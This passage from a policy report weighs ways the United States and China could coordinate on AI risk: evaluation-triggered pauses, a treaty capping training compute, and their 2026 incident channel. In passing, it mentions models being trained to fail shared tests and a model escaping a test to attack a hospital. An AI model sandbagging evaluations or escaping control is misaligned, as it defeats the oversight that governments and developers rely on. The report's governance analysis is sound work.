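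The strength of each of the three positions depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If a few months of extra work are enough, the leading country can do that work and stay ahead, but if it takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough. Sacks's position would be strongest if extra time added little safety, but after the incidents of 2026 that seems the least likely of the three possibilities.

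### What an agreement triggered by evaluations would need

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop comparable work whenever a model in either country became dangerously good at hacking. They would need to use the same tests, and each would suspect the other of training its models on the answers or teaching them to fail. Inspectors from both countries might have to watch the tests and bring new tasks each time. Both sides could first test the same open-weight model to check that their laboratories got the same score.

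The countries would also need to agree on a test and a threshold, and that choice could decide who has to stop first. Each government would have a reason to prefer the test on which its rival did better. In August, GLM-5.3 would have met a threshold of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, but neither of the American models it beat would have. Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April, would have met a threshold of 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index, but GLM-5.3 scored only 160.

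If an evaluation found a dangerous capability, one government would have to tell the other quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) offers some ideas for this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, though it is about a project run by the American government, not a treaty. She recommends requiring reports at a capability level well below the one that triggers a pause. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

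The notice could name the type of danger, the test, the score and the work that had stopped. It would not need to include the attack, the instructions that produced it or the model's weights. But a rival would learn from even this limited notice that the ability could be achieved, and might speed up in response. Giving notice is therefore much safer if each country can also check that the other has stopped.

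Checking a training run is possible in principle, because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips. Checking whether a company is still using a trained model is harder, because running a model can take far fewer chips. The model usually already exists when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, so an agreement triggered by that finding also has to control the model's use.

### A treaty with limits set in advance

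In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that avoids this problem by not waiting for an evaluation. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so countries should limit the computing power used in training before anyone builds a dangerous model.

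| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times the computing power the treaty would allow.

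To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At their peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22. A cheater with one such cluster could therefore secretly carry out a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

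Any fixed limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve, so the treaty would also restrict research into better methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here. They think inspectors could enforce the restriction because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. If they disagreed about relaxing a limit, the limit would stay in place, whereas under company policies development usually continues by default. But the council also approves inspections of suspected violations, so on a literal reading either country could block an inspection of itself. The other could still monitor it with satellites and other intelligence, which the treaty explicitly supports.

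Scher and colleagues want almost every country to join their proposed agreement. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and then sanctions, and members could eventually take direct action to disrupt a dangerous project. Amodei, by contrast, would keep export controls on China even while the two countries cooperated on safety, which would make it harder to offer China chips in return for accepting inspections.

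The treaty is easier to verify than an evaluation trigger because inspectors can count chips and operations without agreeing on what a model can do. But its limits would stop many harmless models, and nobody knows whether 10^24 operations is the right number. Evidence about safety would matter more when deciding whether to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent several years successfully solving alignment problems and there is broad agreement that their methods work.

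The proposal is also weaker now than when Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. They wanted to act before anyone trained a model that was dangerous to run. They acknowledged that if someone did, or if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. By late 2026 companies had models that could break into major software on their own, and AI was speeding up AI research. A treaty signed now would probably need those more invasive controls, which would be very hard to apply to models people have already downloaded.

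### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their treaty, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent. The United States and China took a small step of this kind when Xi Jinping visited Washington. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the two governments planned their next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

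If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation over a hotline might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that such an accident is possible.

However, the announcements do not define "incident". OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August might not have counted as one, because they came from a test result and nothing had gone wrong. The announcements also set no common threshold, and they do not require either country to report a test result that crosses a danger threshold, let inspectors check computing power, or make any developer stop.

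Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Xi's statement does not commit China to a limit, but American negotiators could ask what it means in practice. They could begin by proposing that both countries use the hotline to report alarming test results as well as accidents. Neither side would have to reveal a dangerous method or admit inspectors.
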